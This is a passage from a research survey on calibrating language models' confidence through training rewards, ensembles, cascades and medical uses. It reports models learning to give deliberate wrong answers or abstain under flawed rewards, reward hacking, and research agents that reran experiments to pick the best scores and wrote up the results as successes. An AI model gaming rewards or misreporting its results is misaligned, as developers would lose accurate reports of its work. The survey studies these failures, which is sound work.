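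A proper scoring rule does not prevent the problem. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a developer subtracts this penalty from the reward for correctness, the model scores higher on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 0.65 probability of being correct.

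Damani and colleagues compared two training rewards in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and could either predict the next one or give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer at confidence 0 nearly every time. Its accuracy was 0, but its ECE and Brier score were also 0, which is perfect. With the RLCR reward, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02, so a developer who looked only at calibration would have chosen the model trained with the logarithmic score.

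Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe. (They are a different group from the one behind *Too Consistent to Detect*.) Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require three things:

- A right answer earns more, and a wrong one less, as the stated confidence rises.
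- Stating the true probability earns the highest average reward.
- With honest reporting, an answer that is more likely to be right earns more.

A reward that is indifferent on some of these points, such as plain RLVR, counts as weakly safe. Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth reward is at least weakly safe exactly when

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of the two functions, and f(0) and g(0) are their values as the confidence approaches 0. The first part makes honesty the best policy. The second rules out deliberate errors, because it means that a right answer at almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. For RLCR, both ratios are −2, and f(0) and g(0) are both 0. With the squared gap weighted by 2, f(0) is 1 − 2 = −1 while g(0) is still 0, so the reward fails. A developer can do this second check in a minute.

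The same theory covers rewards based on penalties for wrong answers, like those in the open-rubric tests of the previous section. Suppose a model takes a test at every confidence threshold t from 0 to 1 at once. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The stated confidence c decides which tests the model answers, namely those with a threshold below c. If w(t) is the weight of each test, the rewards are

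f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

Tan and colleagues prove that every such reward is at least weakly safe. Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward. At a confidence of 0.9, for example, this reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one.

Training with a single threshold teaches a model much less. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, then tested it with an instruction never to abstain. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA, because the reward had only trained it to judge whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. They also warn that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may never learn to solve them, because it stops trying.

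### Where models learned to fail on purpose

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with various rewards. The table shows its accuracy with three of them. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are mathematics datasets, and the HotpotQA questions had two source paragraphs removed at random.

| Questions | Correctness only | Squared gap, weight 1 (RLCR) | Squared gap, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
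| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

On DeepMath, the model trained with a weight of 2 stopped trying to answer altogether. On HotpotQA, it mostly stopped trying on the harder questions, as the theory predicts, often giving replies like "Unknown" with confidence 0. On BigMath, the weight had no visible effect, even on questions the model usually got wrong, and the researchers do not determine why.

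"Unknown" may be better for a user than a guess with a 10% chance of being right. But the DeepMath model declined every problem, including easy ones, half of which it could have learned to solve. The partial failure on HotpotQA is harder to spot, because overall accuracy falls only moderately and calibration can look good. A developer should therefore compare accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a model trained on correctness alone.

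A safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward almost three times as much as stating 0.5, while under RLCR both lower it equally. This asymmetry should appeal to a hospital, but a model trained with this reward had an accuracy of only 33.1% on easy DeepMath problems. The theory describes the best policy for a given reward, but training may not find it.

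### How well RLCR works

The table shows Damani and colleagues' main results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA. The unfamiliar tasks are six other datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The classifier is a second language model of the same size, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
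|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, but a constant score of 0.63 would do the same for the RLVR model. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is more valuable, because recalibration can't provide it. However, the RLVR model's token probabilities for the answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. Their ECE was poor, at 0.36, but recalibration might have fixed that. A developer with access to token probabilities may therefore gain little from RLCR on a familiar task.

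The advantage is clearer on unfamiliar tasks, where the AUROC of the token probabilities fell to 0.60 and RLCR's was 0.68. RLCR is still poorly calibrated on these tasks, however, with an ECE of 0.21. The model also sometimes gives high confidence to several contradictory answers. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question and added up the confidence in each distinct one, the total was often above 1.

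Most of the improvement comes from the reward, and a smaller part from the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the RLVR model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Results vary by model and subject. RLCR lowered the ECE of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from another developer, from 0.38 under RLVR to 0.09, but it lowered the ECE of the newer Qwen3-8B only from 0.36 to 0.23. In mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier matched that ECE and had a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67.

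Briefly training the model on 500 written analyses before RLCR also raised that AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, a habit from mathematics training. Adding one line to the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

### The cost in accuracy

In theory, RLCR doesn't sacrifice accuracy, and on HotpotQA it lost less than a percentage point. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found larger losses in models trained on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B solved 54.8% of mathematics problems after RLCR and 56.9% after RLVR, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 52.1% after RLCR and 59.5% after RLVR.

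Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict between the two goals. In the earlier example with eight responses, the two correct responses both stated a confidence of 0.9. Making them more likely raises accuracy but also raises average confidence, which is already too high. Average confidence falls if responses that state 0.9 become less likely, but so does the chance of a correct answer. Ma and colleagues prove that these two adjustments conflict whenever a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often correct.

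Their method, DCPO, separately rewards the reasoning and answer for being correct and the tokens that state the confidence for being close to a target. The target is a weighted average of whether that response was right (1 or 0) and the share of right responses in its group, which all answer the same question. With equal weights and 2 of 8 responses right, the target is 0.625 for a right response and 0.125 for a wrong one. For Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of RLVR and beat that of RLCR by 4.3%. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 before training.

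The share of the group that was right measures capability, so giving it more weight makes the target steadier but makes the confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. DCPO also uses the absolute gap instead of the squared gap, and Tan and colleagues object that this is not a proper scoring rule. With the absolute gap, if the target were the outcome alone, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 100% confidence. Including the group's share in the target counteracts this.

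### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

All these methods have the model write its confidence as a number, which limits what it can learn. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training uses only the values the model happens to write. If the model never writes 0.3, training can't reinforce that value, even when it would have received a higher reward.

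Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that on programming tasks, models trained with RLVR, RLCR and DCPO all used only a handful of different confidence values, and often gave right and wrong answers the same one. But Damani and colleagues' model used most of the range on HotpotQA, so the problem may depend on the task.

Fan and colleagues set aside two tokens, H and L, and calculate the confidence from the probabilities the model gives them at a fixed point after the answer:

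confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

If H has a probability of 0.06 and L of 0.02, the confidence is 0.75. The software computes this number instead of sampling it, so it can calculate exactly how a small change to each parameter would affect the calibration error and adjust the parameters accordingly. The model also learns more from surprises, such as a wrong answer given with high confidence. The researchers report better accuracy and calibration than with RLCR or DCPO in mathematics and programming. The method suits only products whose developer controls the software that reads the token probabilities.

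### Other training targets

A model can also learn to state how much its answers vary. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to each training question and measure how widely their meanings differ, much as semantic entropy does. They use Platt scaling to turn this measure into a probability of error, then reward the model for stating a number close to that probability. After training, the model can give in a single response an uncertainty estimate that would otherwise require many samples.

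For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia and search-engine questions, training with the entropy target reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.07. Training on the Brier score alone, with the answers fixed in advance, reduced it to 0.16. On school mathematics, which the model had not trained on, the ECE was 0.03 with the entropy target and 0.33 with the Brier score. Although the entropy target gave better-calibrated scores, the two methods ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83 on the trivia and search-engine questions and 0.67 for both on mathematics. Like repeated sampling, the entropy target probably misses errors that the model always repeats.

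Lee and Lee train the model to state two confidences, one in its answer and one in its reasoning. They subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward. For a right answer, the penalty grows with the gap between the two confidences, and for a wrong answer it grows with the confidence in the reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, this lowered the ECE from 0.20 under RLCR to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. It also recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost.

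Part of the gain in calibration may come from a bias in the reward, which is highest when the model states a confidence slightly below the true probability, because the extra penalty grows with confidence. For example, if both parts of the penalty had a weight of 0.5, the reward for an answer with a 50% chance of being right would be highest at a stated confidence of 0.44. This bias helps an overconfident model but would make an already calibrated one underconfident. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.54 with either method, barely better than chance.

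*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions that have several plausible answers by listing them with a probability for each. In one medical case, the model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the average squared gap between each answer's probability and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a dataset of diagnoses where several can count as correct, Qwen3-8B trained this way listed an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.65 when an RLCR model answered three times. It also used about a third of the tokens. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model.

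In that medical case the three probabilities add up to exactly 1, which leaves no room for a fourth disease. This habit hurt calibration on a hard version of HotpotQA, where the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The ECE of the first answer was 0.31, much worse than the 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Training did not correct the habit, although in principle it could have.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) has a different goal, which is to make a model's stated confidence *faithful*, meaning that it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful by this definition. The training rewards faithful confidence, along with accuracy and ordinary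 calibration. It also has the model predict how faithful its confidence scores are, and gives extra weight to good responses for which this prediction was accurate. A second model then turns the confidence scores into hedged wording.

Training with the predictions raised the faithfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten datasets. The same training without them left it at 0.51. For a Llama model, the predictions raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84, but the Brier score, which depends on whether the answers were right and where lower is better, was 0.26 with them and 0.20 without. Faithfulness helps a user judge how firmly a model holds to an answer, but a doctor or lawyer deciding whether to rely on the answer needs confidence that matches how often the model is right.

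### Frontier models

The training results above come from models with at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. Larger models might learn to give better confidence scores because they store more knowledge, or they might be better at exploiting a flawed reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that deliberate errors depend partly on a model's size, but nobody has published a test of this on a frontier model.

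Liu and colleagues tested some large commercial models without training them. Even with a prompt designed to help, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, all below the trained 8-billion-parameter models. However, the large models were much more accurate. Newer versions have since replaced them.

Researchers from Google and Alibaba contributed to some of these papers, but that doesn't show that either company uses the methods in its products. Developers rarely publish calibration results, so outsiders can't tell whether post-training helped or harmed calibration. To find out, customers would need the developer's results on the same questions before and after post-training, including questions from fields the training did not cover. If a model abstains more often than its predecessor, that is only weak evidence that it was trained to state calibrated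 confidence, because a reward with a single penalty for errors could have the same effect.

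## How uncertainty can direct data collection, computation and model choice

Developers also use uncertainty estimates to decide which examples people should label, which answers to reward in training and how much computation to spend on a question. A poor estimate used in training can affect every later answer because it changes the model.

### Choosing which examples to label

Human labels are expensive, so a team wants to label the examples that will improve the model most. In *active learning*, the team runs the model on unlabelled examples and sends annotators the ones the model is most uncertain about. The same method works for a *reward model*, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. If a calibrated reward model gives answer A a 51% chance of being preferred, a human verdict on that pair provides about 1 bit of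 information on average, compared with 0.08 bits if the chance is 99%.

However, the extra information may be noise. If people are evenly split between two answers, a single verdict depends mostly on which annotator gave it. The model will be just as unsure about the next such pair, so these pairs will keep ranking at the top of the list for annotation.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 questions includes 500 flawed ones that have no right answer. The model is unsure about all 500 and about 1,500 of the others, so flawed questions make up 5% of the pool but 25% of the annotation queue. After training on the labels, the model is unsure about only 500 answerable questions in the next similar pool, but still unsure about all 500 flawed ones, which now make up half of the queue. Annotators therefore need a way to mark questions as unanswerable, and the team should have several people label some of the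 same items to see where they disagree. The team could also use a measure of ambiguity, like the one Vashurin and colleagues tested, to remove some flawed questions before annotation.

Questions that are too hard for the model cause a similar problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which labels are worth buying for RLVR. For questions without a label, they treated the most common answer among the model's own responses as correct. A true label changes the training only if that majority answer is wrong, and they measure by how much:

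value of a label = √(Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

Here Aᵢ is response *i*'s reward minus its group's average reward when the true answer sets the rewards, and Ãᵢ is the same quantity when the majority answer sets them. Both are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If five of eight responses give the same wrong answer and two of the other three are right, the label has a value of 5.3. If none of the three is right, the value is only 2.8, because every response then gets a reward of 0 and the model has no correct response to learn from. If the majority answer is right, the value is 0.

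On mathematics problems with three Qwen3 models, choosing questions by this value gave the largest improvement. When the researchers chose questions at random or by how the model's answers were distributed, training still collapsed. They couldn't calculate the value before buying a label, so they trained two small classifiers to predict it. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the highest-scoring questions keep that answer as their label. The second ranks the remaining questions by the expected value of a label. The researchers buy labels for the top-ranked questions and drop the rest.

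With labels for 20% of the questions, this method consistently beat training on majority answers alone and came much closer to the results of training with every label. But the aim was to get the best saved version from each run, and finding that version requires additional labelled questions.

Ranking by uncertainty also misses errors that a model makes with full confidence. A team should spend part of its budget on randomly chosen examples, which can reveal such errors. These examples can also serve as a calibration set if the team keeps them out of training.

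### Penalising disagreement among reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kinds of answer, training will find them, which is known as *reward hacking*. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey, list the prevention of reward hacking among the uses of uncertainty estimates. One approach is to train several reward models and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

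reward = average score − λ · standard deviation of the scores

The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. Suppose three reward models score a plain answer 7, 7 and 7, and a strange one 10, 9 and 5. The strange answer has the higher average, 8 against 7. With λ = 1, the strange answer's reward drops to 5.8, while the plain answer's stays at 7.

The penalty fails if all the reward models make the same mistake. For example, if the annotators tended to choose longer answers, all three models may have learned to overrate length. If each gives a padded answer a 9, the standard deviation is 0 and there is no penalty.

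Adding more reward models does not solve this. Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If both parts have a standard deviation of 1, the total error of one model has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.10 and averaging a hundred to 1.005, but never below 1. Disagreement between the models measures only the part they do not share.

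Training can even make shared errors more prominent, because the penalty removes the reward for answers on which the models disagree but leaves it for answers they all overrate. Reward models built from different comparisons and different base models should share fewer errors, but Gorbett and colleagues' results on true and false claims suggest that changing the model family alone helps little. Developers still need people to read a sample of the highest-scoring answers as training goes on. They also have to keep λ moderate, because a large penalty favours safe, conventional answers over good but unusual ones.

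### Training on the model's own confidence

Some researchers train models without any labels. Most commonly, the model answers a question several times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer. Other methods give a higher reward when the model's token probabilities show less uncertainty. Both approaches assume that confident answers tend to be right.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what such rewards do to a single question. With the majority-vote reward, the most that one update can do is

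new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with 40% of the responses could rise to 64%, then 83%, 93% and 97%. Real updates are smaller, but they go in the same direction. The researchers prove that the share approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and every update increases its share. Whether the answer is right makes no difference to the formula.

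They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

In a separate test, the model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low uncertainty. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

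Other rewards failed because of how they were calculated. When the reward was the product of all the token probabilities, the model learned to write very short responses, because each extra token lowers the product. When the reward favored low average uncertainty per token, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Wang and colleagues found that wrong majority answers cause most of the damage. When they excluded those answers from training, accuracy stayed stable. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation for why many problems go wrong together. A parameter that affects a single problem is reinforced only by that problem, while one that pushes all answers towards a certain format or value is reinforced by every problem at once. Correcting the imbalance between answers did not prevent the collapse, which then took another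 shared form.

The experiments by He and colleagues do not show that the collapse is inevitable, although they call it that. One of their models, a small Qwen model already trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. Training also stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more.

It is also unclear what the early gains consist of. In one test, the model trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, yet its scores on two competitions improved, so the gains can't have come from learning those answers. There are two proposed explanations, and in both the model makes better use of abilities it already had. He and colleagues think that training the model to give its most common answer more consistently helps on other problems where that answer is right. They also cite earlier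 work that attributes early gains to learning the expected output format.

The time until collapse may serve as a test for choosing which model to train. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The researchers say the test needs no labels, but they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, which a team can't measure without the true answers.

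This kind of training also makes agreement useless as a confidence score, because nearly all responses to any given question agree. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several remedies, including penalties for overconfident errors and extra reward for responses that differ in meaning. RLCR, the calibration reward described in the previous section, avoids the problem by comparing confidence with known answers. Where no answers are known, He et al. recommend rewards from an outside check, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof.

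### Stopping and weighting reasoning attempts

Confidence estimates can also save computation after training. A common way to improve accuracy on hard problems is to have the model solve each one many times and take a majority vote, but this takes a lot of computation. For Qwen3-8B, going from one attempt per problem to 512 raised accuracy on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, from 68% to 82% and used 100 million extra tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses token probabilities to discard low-confidence attempts.

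They calculate the confidence at each token from the k most likely candidates:

token confidence = −(1/k) · Σⱼ ln pⱼ

A model's confidence at each token can be measured by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the leading candidates. Two candidates at 0.5 each give a score of 0.69, while candidates at 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, because the unlikely candidate has a large negative logarithm. The score is not a probability of being right, but it can rank attempts at the same problem. An average over a whole attempt can hide a weak passage, so the method uses stretches of about 2,000 tokens, such as the least confident one or the last one.

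In the first version of the method, the model completes all 512 attempts. The software then keeps the 10% (about 51) whose endings the model was most confident in, and weights their votes by confidence. The table shows the accuracy on AIME and on HMMT, another competition.

| Model and competition | One attempt | Majority of 512 | All 512, weighted by average confidence | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
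| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |

Weighting the votes without discarding any attempts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points across all 14 combinations of model and test, which fits Althoubi's finding that weighted votes rarely change the outcome. Any larger gain came from discarding attempts. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to less than one problem, while DeepSeek-8B's gain on HMMT amounts to about four.

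GPT-OSS-120B did worse on HMMT with the filter because some of its most confident attempts were wrong. Suppose 60% of the attempts at a problem are right, but most of the 10% with the highest confidence share a wrong answer. Keeping only that 10% changes the majority vote from right to wrong. Keeping the most confident 90% avoided the drop on HMMT but lost most of the gains elsewhere.

The second version saves computation. The model first completes 16 attempts at a problem, which are used to set a confidence threshold for that problem. The software then stops any further attempt as soon as its confidence falls below the threshold, and ends the vote once one answer has 95% of the weight. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B reached 97.9% accuracy with 84.7% fewer tokens than 512 full attempts. The paper's summary reports this saving alongside the 99.9% accuracy, but that accuracy came from the first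 version, which does not save any tokens. Part of the saving comes from ending the vote early, which a plain majority vote could also do.

Newer methods refine the stopping rule. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), for example, tracks how confidence changes during an attempt instead of comparing it with a fixed threshold. Such a rule could still miss an error if the model is confident in its wrong answer from the start.

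### Passing hard questions to a larger model

In a *cascade*, a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one if its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose an answer costs 1 from the small model and 20 from the large one, and the small model passes on 30% of the questions:

average cost = 1 + 0.30 × 20 = 7

Having a small model pass only some questions to a large model costs 65% less than using the large model for everything. The effect on accuracy depends on which questions the small model passes to the large one. Suppose that 70 of 100 questions are easy and 30 are hard. The small model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, and the large model gets 95% and 80%.

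| System | Passed on | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 1 | 75% |
| Cascade, accurate scores | 30%, all hard | 7 | 87% |
| Cascade, overconfident scores | 5%, all hard | 2 | 77% |
| Cascade, scores unrelated to difficulty | 30%, at random | 7 | about 80% |
| Cascade, underconfident scores | 96%, including all hard ones | 20.2 | about 90% |
| Large model alone | – | 20 | 90.5% |

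In a cascade, an overconfident small model answers most of the hard questions itself and gets many of them wrong. These errors are easy to overlook because the cascade costs so little to run. An underconfident small model passes so many questions to the large model that the cascade costs more than using the large model alone. Recalibration can fix both problems, but it can't help much if the small model's confidence scores are unrelated to difficulty.

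Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, tested a cascade of two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In their system, COREA, they train the small model to state a confidence close to the share of its sampled answers that are right. The threshold is the large model's average accuracy. The results on 500 mathematics problems were:

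| System | Passed on | Accuracy | Cost compared with the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | – | 69.0% | – |
| Small model trained on correctness only, stated confidence | 1.0% | 57.6% | −82.0% |
| Same small model, classifier on its activations | 41.7% | 63.3% | −35.7% |
| Small model trained with a squared-gap penalty, as in RLCR | 72.5% | 66.3% | +2.5% |
| COREA | 59.9% | 67.5% | −6.7% |

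The small model trained only on correctness was so overconfident that the cascade was no more accurate than the small model alone. COREA lost 1.5 points of accuracy but saved little. It saved more on problems from datasets it had not trained on, cutting costs by 21.5% in mathematics and 16.8% in other subjects while losing 1.7 points of accuracy in each.

The savings are modest partly because the large model cost only about four times as much as the small one. If it cost 20 times as much and the small model still sent it 59.9% of the questions, the saving would be about 35%. Hard questions also take longer to answer. The published costs imply that the questions COREA sent to the large model cost about 13% more to answer than that model's average question.

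There is less evidence that COREA's training works better than a classifier. Both had an average AUROC of 0.72 across all the datasets, so they ranked answers equally well. Much of COREA's higher accuracy in the table may come from sending more questions to the larger model, and a different threshold or recalibration could narrow the gap. A separate model that predicted from the question alone whether the small model would succeed had an AUROC of only 0.56.

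Setting the threshold at the large model's average accuracy is simple but not optimal, because questions that are hard for the small model are often hard for the large one too. Passing on a question that the large model would also get wrong only adds cost, as with the fallible reviewer in the earlier cost rule. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering COREA's threshold from 0.69 to 0.4 reduced costs by another 14% and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

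A team that can't train the small model can still correct its scores. Li and colleagues' method lowers confidence for each token at which two models' predictions differ sharply, and it also works when both are outside models. In the simplest version, confidence starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on mathematics problems, this kind of correction reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 32–40% to 14–16%. In a cascade, running the two extra models would reduce the saving.

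### Results reported by research agents

AI agents now run experiments and write up the results, and developers who act on a write-up need to know how likely its main claim is to hold. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study in which the research group Epoch AI tested this kind of work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

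Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading. But it also slowed training, and at equal training time, without the gains from repeated runs, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The write-ups for both methods implied that they had succeeded.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. Both also explained their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or were based on existing work.

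Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. Suppose the baseline scores 60% on average, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point. A method that changes nothing will also average 60%, but the best of ten runs will average about 61.5%, an apparent gain of 1.5 points.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results, partly because the agents misjudged what is good enough to publish. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Jack Clark's newsletter describes a Lawrence Livermore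 National Laboratory test of whether agents report their uncertainty about experimental results. The laboratory's researchers consider confidently reporting a wrong number worse than honestly stating uncertainty, because people who use the number later can't tell that it is wrong.

A calibrated report of an experiment would give the effect size with a margin of error from repeated runs. It would include the number of variants and reruns the agent tried, counting failures, and explain how the agent chose which result to report. It would also compare the method with a strong baseline using the same amount of compute, cite the earlier work the method builds on, and show the results without the supposedly new part.

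The agent's report would also state a probability that the claim will hold up. For example, an agent might report that its method scored 0.4 points above the baseline over five runs of each, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 1.9, and that it had picked this method from 12 variants before making those runs. It might then give a 60% probability that a new comparison of the same size will favour the method. A developer can rerun a random sample of such experiments and check whether about 60% of the claims given that probability hold up. The report should also include the agent's log, because the transcripts in Epoch AI's test showed why the agents had made the reruns.

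## Uncertainty estimates in medicine

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a diagnosis that remains open. An intensive-care patient has chest pain, shortness of breath and fatigue, but has not had an angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The patient may have had a heart attack, or may have Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a heart-muscle disorder with similar symptoms but different treatment. The clinician needs a probability for each diagnosis, a warning that the angiography is missing, and a reason to order it or call a specialist.

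A single confidence score provides only part of what a clinician needs to decide whether to order a test. Suppose a model gives a heart attack a probability of 0.70, treating the wrong disease costs 1,000, and a test that costs 50 would reduce the chance of a wrong diagnosis to 5%. Treating without the test has an expected cost of 300, and testing first has an expected cost of 50 + 50 = 100, so the clinician should order the test. But if every other possible diagnosis called for the same treatment, the test could not change the decision and would only add its cost, even though the model's confidence would still be 0.70.

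Most measurements of language models' confidence in medical answers come from exam questions, whose writers include the necessary facts and make sure that one of the options is right. A model that gives option A a probability of 0.9 has only compared it with the other options. If a real patient has a 20% chance of having a disease not on the list, the probability of A drops to 0.72. Confidence in an exam answer also can't show whether a patient's record contains enough information, because exam questions always provide enough.

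### Early measurements

Early tests on open-ended medical cases compared three kinds of uncertainty score for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced. Agreement among 15 sampled answers usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities or stated confidence did. For diagnosis, the best AUROC for sample agreement was between 0.68 and 0.79, depending on the model. Nearly all the scores worked better for diagnosis than for choosing a treatment, and stated confidence was consistently too high.

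*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models, also superseded, on 655 licensing-exam questions and two rewordings of each. Each model had to divide 100% confidence among four options. Average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The summary gives a difference of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, but the detailed results show 0.4 to 5.9. Four models were more confident when they were wrong. GPT-4o averaged 64% confidence for right answers and 59% for wrong ones, too close for a clinic to set a useful threshold between them.

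Omar describes the problem mainly as overconfidence, which fits seven of the models. Their average confidence was at least 18 percentage points above their accuracy. Qwen2-7B, for example, was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. The other five models were roughly calibrated or underconfident. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%. Its main weakness was discrimination between right and wrong answers, which recalibration would not fix.

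### Differences between specialties

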